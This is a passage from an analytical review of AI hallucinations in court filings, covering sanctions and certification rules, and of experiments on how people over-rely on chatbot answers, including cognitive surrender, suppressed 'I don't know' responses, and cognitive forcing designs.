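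If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled and courts noticed twice as large a share of the false citations, the number of known cases would rise sixfold, assuming the share of filings with a false citation stayed the same. Even if safeguards halved that share, the number of known cases would still triple.

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. It also misses false citations that no court noticed. Charlotin told NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were many more (MPR News, 2025). To estimate the rate, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings each year. They would still need to know which filings people had written with AI to tell whether a drop in the rate came from safer use or less use.

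### Legal tools that link to sources

AI tools made for lawyers search a database of real legal documents, then write an answer based on what they find, with links. Some companies advertised this as a way to eliminate or avoid hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, including one on Westlaw, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 but far more often than the companies' advertising suggested.

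These rates may not apply to current products, but lawyers still get into trouble using those products. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 American cases involving a lawyer name the AI tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These figures do not show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how many filings each one helped to write.

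A tool that retrieves real cases should invent fewer citations, but it can still misquote or misdescribe what it retrieves, as in *Farris*. A lawyer has to open the source to find such errors, but most people who used the fictional chatbot Theta never opened a link.

### More accurate models

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

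If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation even at the lowest rate, and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous and so harder to check. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that a model misdescribed, so the full error rates would be higher.

A model may also cite the wrong case because it cannot find the right one. Demir tested this with passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to choose from five options for what the earlier case had decided, or answer that none was right. Demir had removed the right option from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Six language models chose a wrong option in 38% to 86% of these questions. Many of the models were small and cheap, and those that could reason before answering did so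 at a low setting, so stronger models might do better.

Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong option in 30% of the questions that had no right option, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that had one. Accepting the best language model's answer only when it matched the answer of one of these other models halved the number of wrong citations. A lawyer could start by reading the citations on which the two models disagree.

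### Warnings on the screen

These cases do not show whether on-screen warnings reduce false citations. The *Farris* opinion does not mention whether CoCounsel displayed a warning, and Charlotin's database does not record what users saw. Even if every lawyer in the database had seen one, many others might have checked their citations because of a warning, and they would not appear in the database. Experiments on disclaimers are better evidence, but their results are mixed and none involved lawyers preparing a filing.

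### Certification orders and sanctions

Courts have mostly tried to change what users do. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use. Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. Texas has proposed a similar rule. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered requiring certification but decided against it.

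Lawyers already had a duty to verify what they file, so certification mainly reminds them of it when they file. They could also come to sign it without thinking. Liu and colleagues do not compare courts that have such rules with courts that don't, and none of the other sources cited here measures the rules' effect. Researchers could use Florida's change to measure it by checking random samples of filings from before and after May 2026 and comparing the trend with states that did not change their rules.

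Sanctions vary widely. In the 158 American lawyers' cases where the database records a sum above $1, the median was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. The Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay more than $100,000, according to Reddick, of the law firm Dinsmore & Shohl. That case involved more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

Under the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments, the threat of a fine should make checking more worthwhile, but a small chance of being caught weakens this effect. If a lawyer expects a court to notice one false citation in 50, a $3,000 fine averages $60 per false citation, which may be less than the value of the time needed to check a whole brief. Damage to a career can matter much more than the fine. The Department of Justice reportedly fired the lawyer in *Fivehouse* the day after he testified.

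Courts also tend to reduce sanctions for lawyers who promptly admit a mistake. This encourages honesty once someone has noticed the error, but gives lawyers less reason to check beforehand.

Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions have not solved the problem because the number of cases keeps growing, but this doesn't establish their claim, since the number might have grown faster without sanctions. There is better evidence that being caught doesn't always change a lawyer's behaviour. In February 2026, a New York judge found that one lawyer had submitted false citations or quotations on three occasions (Law360, *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, 2026). She entered judgment against his client, so much of the penalty fell on the client. However, one lawyer's case is weak evidence of how others respond to sanctions.

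### Checking rules and checking tools

After the *Fivehouse* error, the head of the lawyer's office told staff to verify every quotation and legal claim personally in the original source, and required them to take two courses on professional conduct. The court order does not record whether staff complied or made fewer mistakes. Still, a rule that covers every citation has an advantage over a ban on chatbots, because people can pick up an AI answer without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor had cited an invented case, which apparently came from an AI response to an internet search.

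Free access to case law may help people who cannot afford a legal database check citations, but they also have to know that they need to check. Canada has CanLII, a free database of court decisions, and one Canadian tribunal noted that a simple search there would show whether a case exists. Canadian courts still report a growing number of invented citations.

Software could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave AI systems access to legal databases and the web. A system using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. A system using Claude Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. Some false alarms arose because the free database was missing some real cases. A lawyer using either system would still have to open the sources to see which flags were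 right, and would miss some errors by reading only the flagged passages.

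## Experiments in which AI answers replace users' own reasoning

Court records don't show what lawyers would have written without AI. Researchers have to give the same problems to people with and without a chatbot to find out whether its answers replace their own thinking. Two teams did this in 2026, using chatbots that were wrong either half the time or nearly always.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

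In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the problem, as when they use a calculator.

Researchers tested people on seven puzzles from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

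In the first of three preregistered experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. The second group could use the chatbot as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short rationale either way.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
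| Chatbot giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did open the chat, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

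The paper also gives a lower figure, 73.2%, for how often people accepted wrong answers. The 79.8% comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73.2% pools all three, including one in which some people received pay and feedback that made them more careful. Both figures exclude puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. If those puzzles are included, people in the first experiment accepted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which it had one.

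The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so neither figure shows how many mistakes it caused. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, the whole 14.3-point fall in accuracy came from the 52.8% of cases in which they did, a fall of about 27 points in those cases (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So people accepted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, but on balance only about 27 of the 100 led them to miss a puzzle they would have solved alone.

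Shaw and Nave classify every accepted wrong answer as surrender, inferring the thought process from the outcome. This makes it harder to tell how much surrender took place. The classification includes someone who works through the puzzle, arrives at 10 cents and then sees the chatbot give the same wrong answer, even though that person has not stopped thinking. It also misses people who accept a right answer without thinking.

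Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. They solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone, so their confidence rose by twice as much as their accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

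In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. People did not open the chat more often under time pressure, and they followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit).

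In Shaw and Nave's experiments, correct chatbot answers made people more accurate but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Across the pooled experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with a chatbot that was right. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that an accurate chatbot buffers the effects of time pressure. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, more than people working alone with unlimited time, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

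In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from how often people followed right and wrong answers after opening the chat.

| | Solved without chatbot | Solved, chatbot right | Solved, chatbot wrong | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
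|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

This is one of the largest improvements in discrimination between right and wrong answers in any of the experiments on overreliance. People followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they had not just become more reluctant to agree. Neither disclaimers nor two-sided explanations had as large an effect in the earlier experiments, although the tasks differed.

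The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, which chatbot users seldom learn so quickly. People relied on the chatbot less once they saw its mistakes, which suggests that some of their original reliance came from a belief that it was accurate.

Pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles without the chatbot, raising their accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy with the chatbot rose less, from 49.6% to 63.3%, so a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped people who were trying hard. The unaided figures are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

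Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is better than oneself can be the best policy. In their first experiment, for example, accepting every chatbot answer would have earned a score of about 50%, slightly more than people managed alone. Participants also didn't know that the researchers had made the chatbot fail on purpose, so anyone who had found chatbots reliable had reason to expect that accepting its answers would earn more than 50%.

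### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people's earlier decision about whether they know enough to answer.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six questions about visual details in films. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to make up answers to such questions. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

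Some participants could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for its answer. The model ran live in the first experiment. In the others, participants saw one of three answers it had given earlier to each question, and almost all of these answers were wrong. In the fifth experiment, the answer appeared automatically beside the question, much like the AI summaries at the top of search results.

In the last three experiments, the researchers also told half the participants that they would earn 10 cents for each right answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one, and gain or lose nothing for declining to answer.

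| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
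| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The headline figures are accurate but come from different groups of people. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in the second experiment, which had the largest drop. Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% on average across the groups with no money at stake in the last three experiments. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the third experiment, the only one that measured it. In that experiment, only 17% of answers were "I don't know" even without AI, perhaps because asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

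People were more confident with AI but got fewer questions right. Without AI or money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 27.6% of the questions right. With AI, their confidence was 75.9 and they got 10.0% right.

The fall in "I don't know" answers accounts for most, but not all, of the extra mistakes. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, AI raised the share of wrong answers from about 41% to 88%. About 30 percentage points of this increase came from fewer "I don't know" answers, and 17 came from fewer right answers.

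Putting money at stake helped somewhat. People asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and were right more often when they had AI. They also said "I don't know" a little more often, though the increase was not significant in every comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

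People with AI still answered far too often. An answer was worth giving only if it had more than a 50% chance of being right. In the fourth experiment, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without AI and nothing for someone who said "I don't know" every time.

### What the film questions can show

When an AI is usually right, people who say "I don't know" less often may be responding sensibly to better information. To rule out this explanation, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so people did not benefit from relying on its answers.

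Whether it is sensible to rely on an AI depends on what people can know beforehand. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. Someone who has often received correct answers about films from chatbots might reasonably expect another correct answer. The researchers also put the questions to three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right about the other details. People using one of those models might well have scored higher by answering than by saying "I don't know".

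One would also expect any other source of answers to reduce "I don't know" responses. A person who asks a friend about the uniform and hears "blue" will probably write "blue". None of the five experiments included a group that got advice from a friend or a web page, so they don't show that AI has a special effect. The researchers point out that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. But that finding concerns people who already have an opinion, and many of these participants probably had none.

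Some people who gave no answer may also have been avoiding effort rather than admitting ignorance. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know", and the basic payment was only 30 pence. Someone in a hurry could copy an AI answer shown on the screen as easily as type nonsense.

The fall in correct answers is partly due to how the answers were marked. For Monica's vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car", so a vague guess counted as right. The AI's answers named specific cars, such as a Fiat 500, none of which were on the list of accepted answers. The researchers seem to have marked specific answers strictly, since they counted Claude's reply, a Toyota Auris, as a failure even though "a Toyota" was acceptable. With six questions, each is worth almost 17 percentage points, and the average fall in correct answers was about 18. Marking could explain a good part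 of that fall, but not all of it unless nearly everyone without AI guessed "a car".

The same leniency helps in estimating how much people copied. Of the 18 recorded AI answers, two overlapped with acceptable ones (a green turtle, and a white uniform with blue trim), so someone who copied every answer would have scored at most about 11%. People with AI and no money at stake scored 9.2% on average, which suggests that they copied most of the answers they saw.

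Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show what happens when the AI is usually right. People might say "I don't know" just as rarely, but then most of their answers would be correct.

### The argument about "epistemia"

Two of the three researchers behind the film experiments had already argued that AI answers can do harm even when they are right. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, define epistemia as the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". In plainer terms, people accept a claim because it reads well, and nobody has weighed the evidence for it. The argument can be set out like this:

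1. A language model produces likely text. It has no means of forming beliefs, testing them against the world or noticing that it doesn't know.
2. Its answers are nevertheless fluent, confident and complete, and people treat fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker is credible.
3. People therefore tend to accept its answers without evaluating them, so neither the model nor the user has done the evaluating.
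4. Skipping evaluation is a harm in itself, whether or not the answer is true.
5. Making a model more accurate does not make it evaluate claims, and gives users less reason to do so.
6. Therefore, the harm persists when answers are accurate, and greater accuracy may make it worse.

If this is right, factuality fine-tuning can't solve the problem, however well it works. Links to sources and search tools can't solve it either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call them partial mitigations and think they may even make things worse by making the answers seem more authoritative.

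The two sets of experiments support the claim that people often accept fluent answers without evaluating them well. People followed about four in five wrong puzzle answers after opening the chat, and copied most of the invented film details. Their confidence rose in both cases.

The experiments do not support the claim that replacing users' own reasoning with AI answers is harmful when the answers are right, because the only harm they measured was mistakes. When Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right, the share of puzzles people solved rose by 25 percentage points, and the experiment recorded no accompanying harm. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an accurate AI. A direct test would give people only right answers, then ask them to explain the answers or solve a similar problem alone.

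Whether people evaluate an AI's answer depends partly on their own situation, as the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments implies. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more than twice as many wrong answers when they had pay and feedback, although the chatbot was the same. In the fifth film experiment, having money at stake doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, with identical advice. These results also count against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view that epistemia is an architectural phenomenon, arising from the design of language models.

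### Relying on a source without checking it

The most doubtful premise is that skipping evaluation is harmful in itself. People accept most of what they know from others. A traveller believes the departure board, and a patient believes a blood test result, without checking it themselves. Few would call this a failure of judgement. They have not evaluated the particular claim, but they have some grounds for trusting its source, such as a good record or the knowledge that someone will answer for mistakes.

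Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by arguing that it makes sense to trust only a source that could deserve trust, and that a language model can't deserve it because it holds no beliefs. But a thermometer holds no beliefs either, and it is reasonable to rely on one that has proved accurate. Reasonable reliance seems to depend on whether the user has good reason to think the source is reliable on the question at hand.

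At present, a chatbot's good record on some questions is often weak evidence that its next answer will be right. A thermometer that is accurate today will probably be accurate tomorrow, but a model that correctly names one film character's pet may make up the car another character drives, in the same tone. This is a strong reason to check answers, but the concern is about errors, and it shrinks as models make fewer of them or get better at indicating where they might be wrong.

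Skipping evaluation can also do harm when the AI's answer is correct. A judge who copies the right verdict from a machine has not done the job, because the losing side is entitled to reasons that the judge has considered and can defend. A student who copies a correct proof has not learned to write one. People may also lose skills that they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In these cases, the conclusion about epistemia holds even for a perfect model, but it does not hold for someone who only wants to know a fact such as the colour of a football uniform.

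The argument is therefore more convincing if it claims only that skipping evaluation is harmful when evaluating is part of what the person is supposed to do or learn, or when the person has no good grounds for trusting the source. Greater accuracy can give people good grounds for trust, but a student still has to learn and a judge still has to deliberate.

### Whether models can tell what they don't know

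Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely". Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, for instance by noticing uncertainty and holding back an answer. They argue that a model that writes "I'm not sure" is only producing likely words, because it has no internal signal of confidence.

Tian and colleagues made Llama's biographies more accurate by training it on how consistently it answered questions. This could only have worked if its consistency contained information about which of its claims were true. Models can also learn to answer "I don't know", so they don't have to guess, even though they always produce some text.

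A separate program scored the answers by counting how often they agreed, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the program did the monitoring. But the trained model then made fewer false claims without the program's help. Models have at least some metacognition if the word means only having information about likely errors that can change what the system does. These results don't show that models are aware of their own thoughts, which a stricter definition would require.

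However, models use this information badly. The research on hedging found that they tend to state their answers with more confidence than their accuracy justifies. So the argument is still right in its practical warning, even if it exaggerates what models lack.

The conclusion also doesn't depend heavily on the dispute. Even if a model stayed silent whenever it was likely to be wrong, people who relied on its answers would still not have thought about the question themselves.

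### An unequal comparison

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning given by Quattrociocchi and colleagues but object to the reasoning behind it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare humans and language models in seven stages, from taking in information to making a judgement, and find a deep difference at each. Cabitza and Colombo reply that the comparison includes the human's body, history, colleagues and institutions that correct mistakes, but largely leaves out the search tools, interface, users and organisation that surround a model in practice. They argue that the resulting gap is therefore "to a considerable extent, established by its premises".

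They add that the comparison makes people look better than they are, since people also mistake correlations for causes, express too much confidence and fail to withhold judgment when the evidence is weak. For example, even without AI, the average participant in the fourth film experiment would have lost a little money by guessing too often.

According to Cabitza and Colombo, human knowledge has always depended on more than individual minds. Scientists rely on instruments, archives, other people's reports and procedures for catching mistakes. Telescopes and databases contribute to knowledge when people know how to control and check them, even though they don't see or remember as a person does. On this view, one should ask which task people have given the language model and who checks the result.

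They illustrate this with two doctors who use the same model. One asks it a question and reads the answer. The other uses a system that finds the relevant passages in an approved clinical guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, points out where sources conflict, and requires the doctor to verify and sign each statement before it goes into the patient's record. The model's understanding is the same in both cases, but the second doctor is much better placed to evaluate its output.

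This is a good objection to attributing the whole problem to the model. It does not show that the model's limitations are unimportant, and Cabitza and Colombo do not claim that it does. They agree that models lack metacognitive awareness and responsibility, and that a true statement can mislead, for example by presenting a disputed interpretation as settled. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also consider the model's surroundings, discussing search tools, human review and education at some length.

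The example of the two doctors also assumes that the doctor who has to verify and sign each statement actually verifies it. A hurried doctor could sign without reading, just as most users of the fictional chatbot Theta never opened its sources.

### Consequences for governance and education

Although the two papers disagree about theory, they recommend similar measures. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want rules about where AI answers may enter a decision, in addition to rules about what models may output. They would distinguish uses in which the AI assists a person from uses in which its answer effectively becomes the decision. They would require human review for high-stakes decisions, with a named person responsible for the result.

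The MIT Solve experiment suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain, because people with full authority to override an AI may rarely do so. An organisation could call its AI an assistant while its staff approve nearly everything it recommends.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would also replace general labels such as "made with AI" with statements of what the system did not do. A notice might say that the model had not checked any sources, or that it could not have declined to answer. Such a notice gives readers more to act on than a general label, provided it varies from answer to answer.

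Marcoccia and colleagues propose teaching "epistemic literacy" alongside critical thinking. Students would learn to distinguish systems that retrieve evidence from those that compose text, to compare answers with independent sources, and to recognise when a question needs an expert. Organisations would learn to design work so that someone has to justify important claims. Whether such teaching affects people's willingness to say "I don't know" is a question they list for future research.

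Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend habits of verification "proportionate to stakes", which implies that people may accept some answers with little or no checking. That implication fits poorly with the argument that skipping evaluation is always harmful. The advice is sensible, and it is close to the ordinary practice of trusting a source according to its record and how serious a mistake would be.

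Cabitza and Colombo propose judging an AI system by what its users can do with it. They suggest measuring whether people can find the sources behind a claim, detect errors, revise their first judgement and hold back when the evidence is insufficient. They also ask whether people keep their expertise and learn from the system. Researchers can settle these questions by experiment, unlike the question of whether a language model has beliefs. The experiments can also use a model whose answers are all correct.

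## A month of checking news with a chatbot, and designs that make users reason first

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) came close to running such an experiment in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. They gave people a chatbot that was nearly always right about whether news was fake and tested over a month whether people also got better at spotting fakes without it.

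The team, at the MIT Media Lab, recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. After 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, 67 remained. They took part in 40-minute sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, each with three stages:

1. Participants judged alone whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. Two were fakes made with AI.
2. They discussed the same four items with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
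3. They judged four new items alone.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and could search the web. It argued with people who had judged an item wrongly and supported those who had judged it correctly. Talking to it raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Results on the two unaided tests were less encouraging.

| Unaided test | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
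|---|---|
| Start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (p = .127) |
| End of the session, after using the chatbot | −15.3 points (p < .001) |

The second row shows the widely reported 15.3% fall. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from "before the study started", but the baseline was the test at the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot. With four new items per session, the fall is about 0.6 of an item per person.

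The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people took it two weeks after last using the chatbot. The fall on that test could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. So the study doesn't firmly show a lasting loss of skill, but it is evidence against a large gain.

The decline at the end of the sessions came almost entirely from people calling more fake items real, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. They seem to have become worse at telling real from fake, rather than just more willing to believe everything, which would have raised their accuracy on real items.

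Dependence on the chatbot is only one possible cause of the decline in accuracy. No group did the same tasks without a chatbot for comparison. People may have lost interest by the third session, especially as they earned the same whatever they answered. They also took the last test after as many as 36 rounds of conversation, and Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. The researchers spread only 49 news items across the sessions, and their statistical model did not adjust for differences between items. If the last session happened to have harder fakes, accuracy would also have fallen.

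### A loss without accepted errors

Participants in the study had few chatbot errors to accept, because the researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants' reliance was close to ideal by the usual measures. Those who had first judged an item correctly kept their answer in 98.7% of conversations, and those who had judged it wrongly changed their answer in 81.1%.

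If people did become worse at spotting fakes, false answers from the chatbot can't explain much of the decline. More plausibly, people relied on its answers instead of looking for signs of a fake themselves. Factuality fine-tuning would not help, because the chatbot was already right about these items, and its accuracy gave people a good reason to rely on it.

Many participants thought they were learning. In every session, the researchers asked whether the AI had taught them to identify false information, then grouped them by how their answers changed. They put 18 of the 67 (27%) in a group that began sceptical and came to feel that the chatbot had taught them something. Another 12 were positive throughout. Rani and colleagues contrast the first group's confidence with its declining performance, but the decline they report is the average for all participants, so these 18 people may not have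 got worse. The groups are also loosely defined, as the paper uses one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

### Chatbots that tell and chatbots that ask

Danry told MIT News that an AI is more likely to foster reliance if it "tells" people the answer, and better at teaching them to work it out if it "asks." The news study offers only weak support for this, because every participant used the same chatbot. The researchers had a language model label the conversations for 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in an image, and checked which strategies were associated with higher accuracy on fakes.

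| When people judged the fakes | Correlation between guiding questions and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | 0.46 (p = .001) |
| With the chatbot | −0.18 |
| After using the chatbot | 0.29 (p = .047) |

The researchers read the last two rows as a sign that questions slow people down at first and help them later. But the correlation is strongest for judgements that people made before the chatbot had asked them anything in that session. Perhaps the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. With so many strategies and three sets of judgements, a p-value of .047 could also easily arise by chance. Not all kinds of questions were linked to better results, since people tended to do worse after the chatbot asked how confident they were (r = −0.42).

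An earlier experiment is better evidence because it compared the two approaches directly. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got explanations from an AI that was always right, and some got the same kind of information phrased as a question. For instance, instead of stating that one case doesn't prove a general rule, a questioning AI might ask whether one case is enough.

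People who got questions recognised more of the flawed arguments than people who got explanations, even though the explanations were always correct. The questions seem to have made people use information they would otherwise have read and ignored. However, the abstract reports this gain only for flawed arguments. Questions that just made people more suspicious would produce the same gain, but would also lead them to reject more sound arguments. People could also see the questions while they judged the arguments, so the gain doesn't show that they reasoned better once the questions were gone.

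*Contrastive explanations* give people the answer but still seem to teach them something. An ordinary explanation argues for the AI's choice. A contrastive one starts from a prediction of what the person would probably choose and explains why the AI's choice differs. For example, someone planning a low-carbohydrate meal might expect to cut out the sauce, and the explanation would show why the rice matters more. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 628 people. Contrastive explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than ordinary ones did, without making their decisions less accurate.

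This suggests that a statement can make people think about a problem, just as a question can, if it addresses the mistake they were about to make. But addressing people's own reasoning may not be enough, since the chatbot in the news study was supposed to do that too and its users showed no lasting gain. The studies' tasks and tests differed too much for a direct comparison.

### Cognitive forcing

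People can still wait for the answer when a chatbot asks them questions. Other designs withhold or delay the AI's advice so that people have to think first. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

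They tested three forcing designs:

- **On demand.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** People decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their decision.
- **Wait.** People saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

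| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both the removal and the replacement right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Designs that made users reason first reduced overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points (p = .003) when people chose what to remove from a meal. But on meals where the AI was wrong, these users still did far worse than people without an AI, and their results across all meals did not improve.

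A rough calculation from the averages shows why. With forcing, people found the right ingredient on 57% of all meals and on 27% of those where the AI was wrong, which implies about 67% of those where it was right, compared with about 72% with immediate suggestions. Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. These effects nearly cancel out for an AI that is right three times in four. If they stayed the same, forcing would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

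Even so, the designs improved discrimination as well as making people more reluctant to follow the AI. On these figures, d′ rose from about 0.22 to 0.49, which is still poor. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for right answers and showing them their mistakes improved discrimination much more, although the tasks differed.

### Who benefited, and who minded

People differ in how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by their scores on a short questionnaire about this trait, and concluded that designs meant to make users think mainly helped the higher-scoring half.

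| | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Each cell gives the result first with immediate suggestions, then with forcing. In the lower half, only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the improvement in the upper half. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the two groups comes mostly from the third row, where few people in either group succeeded.

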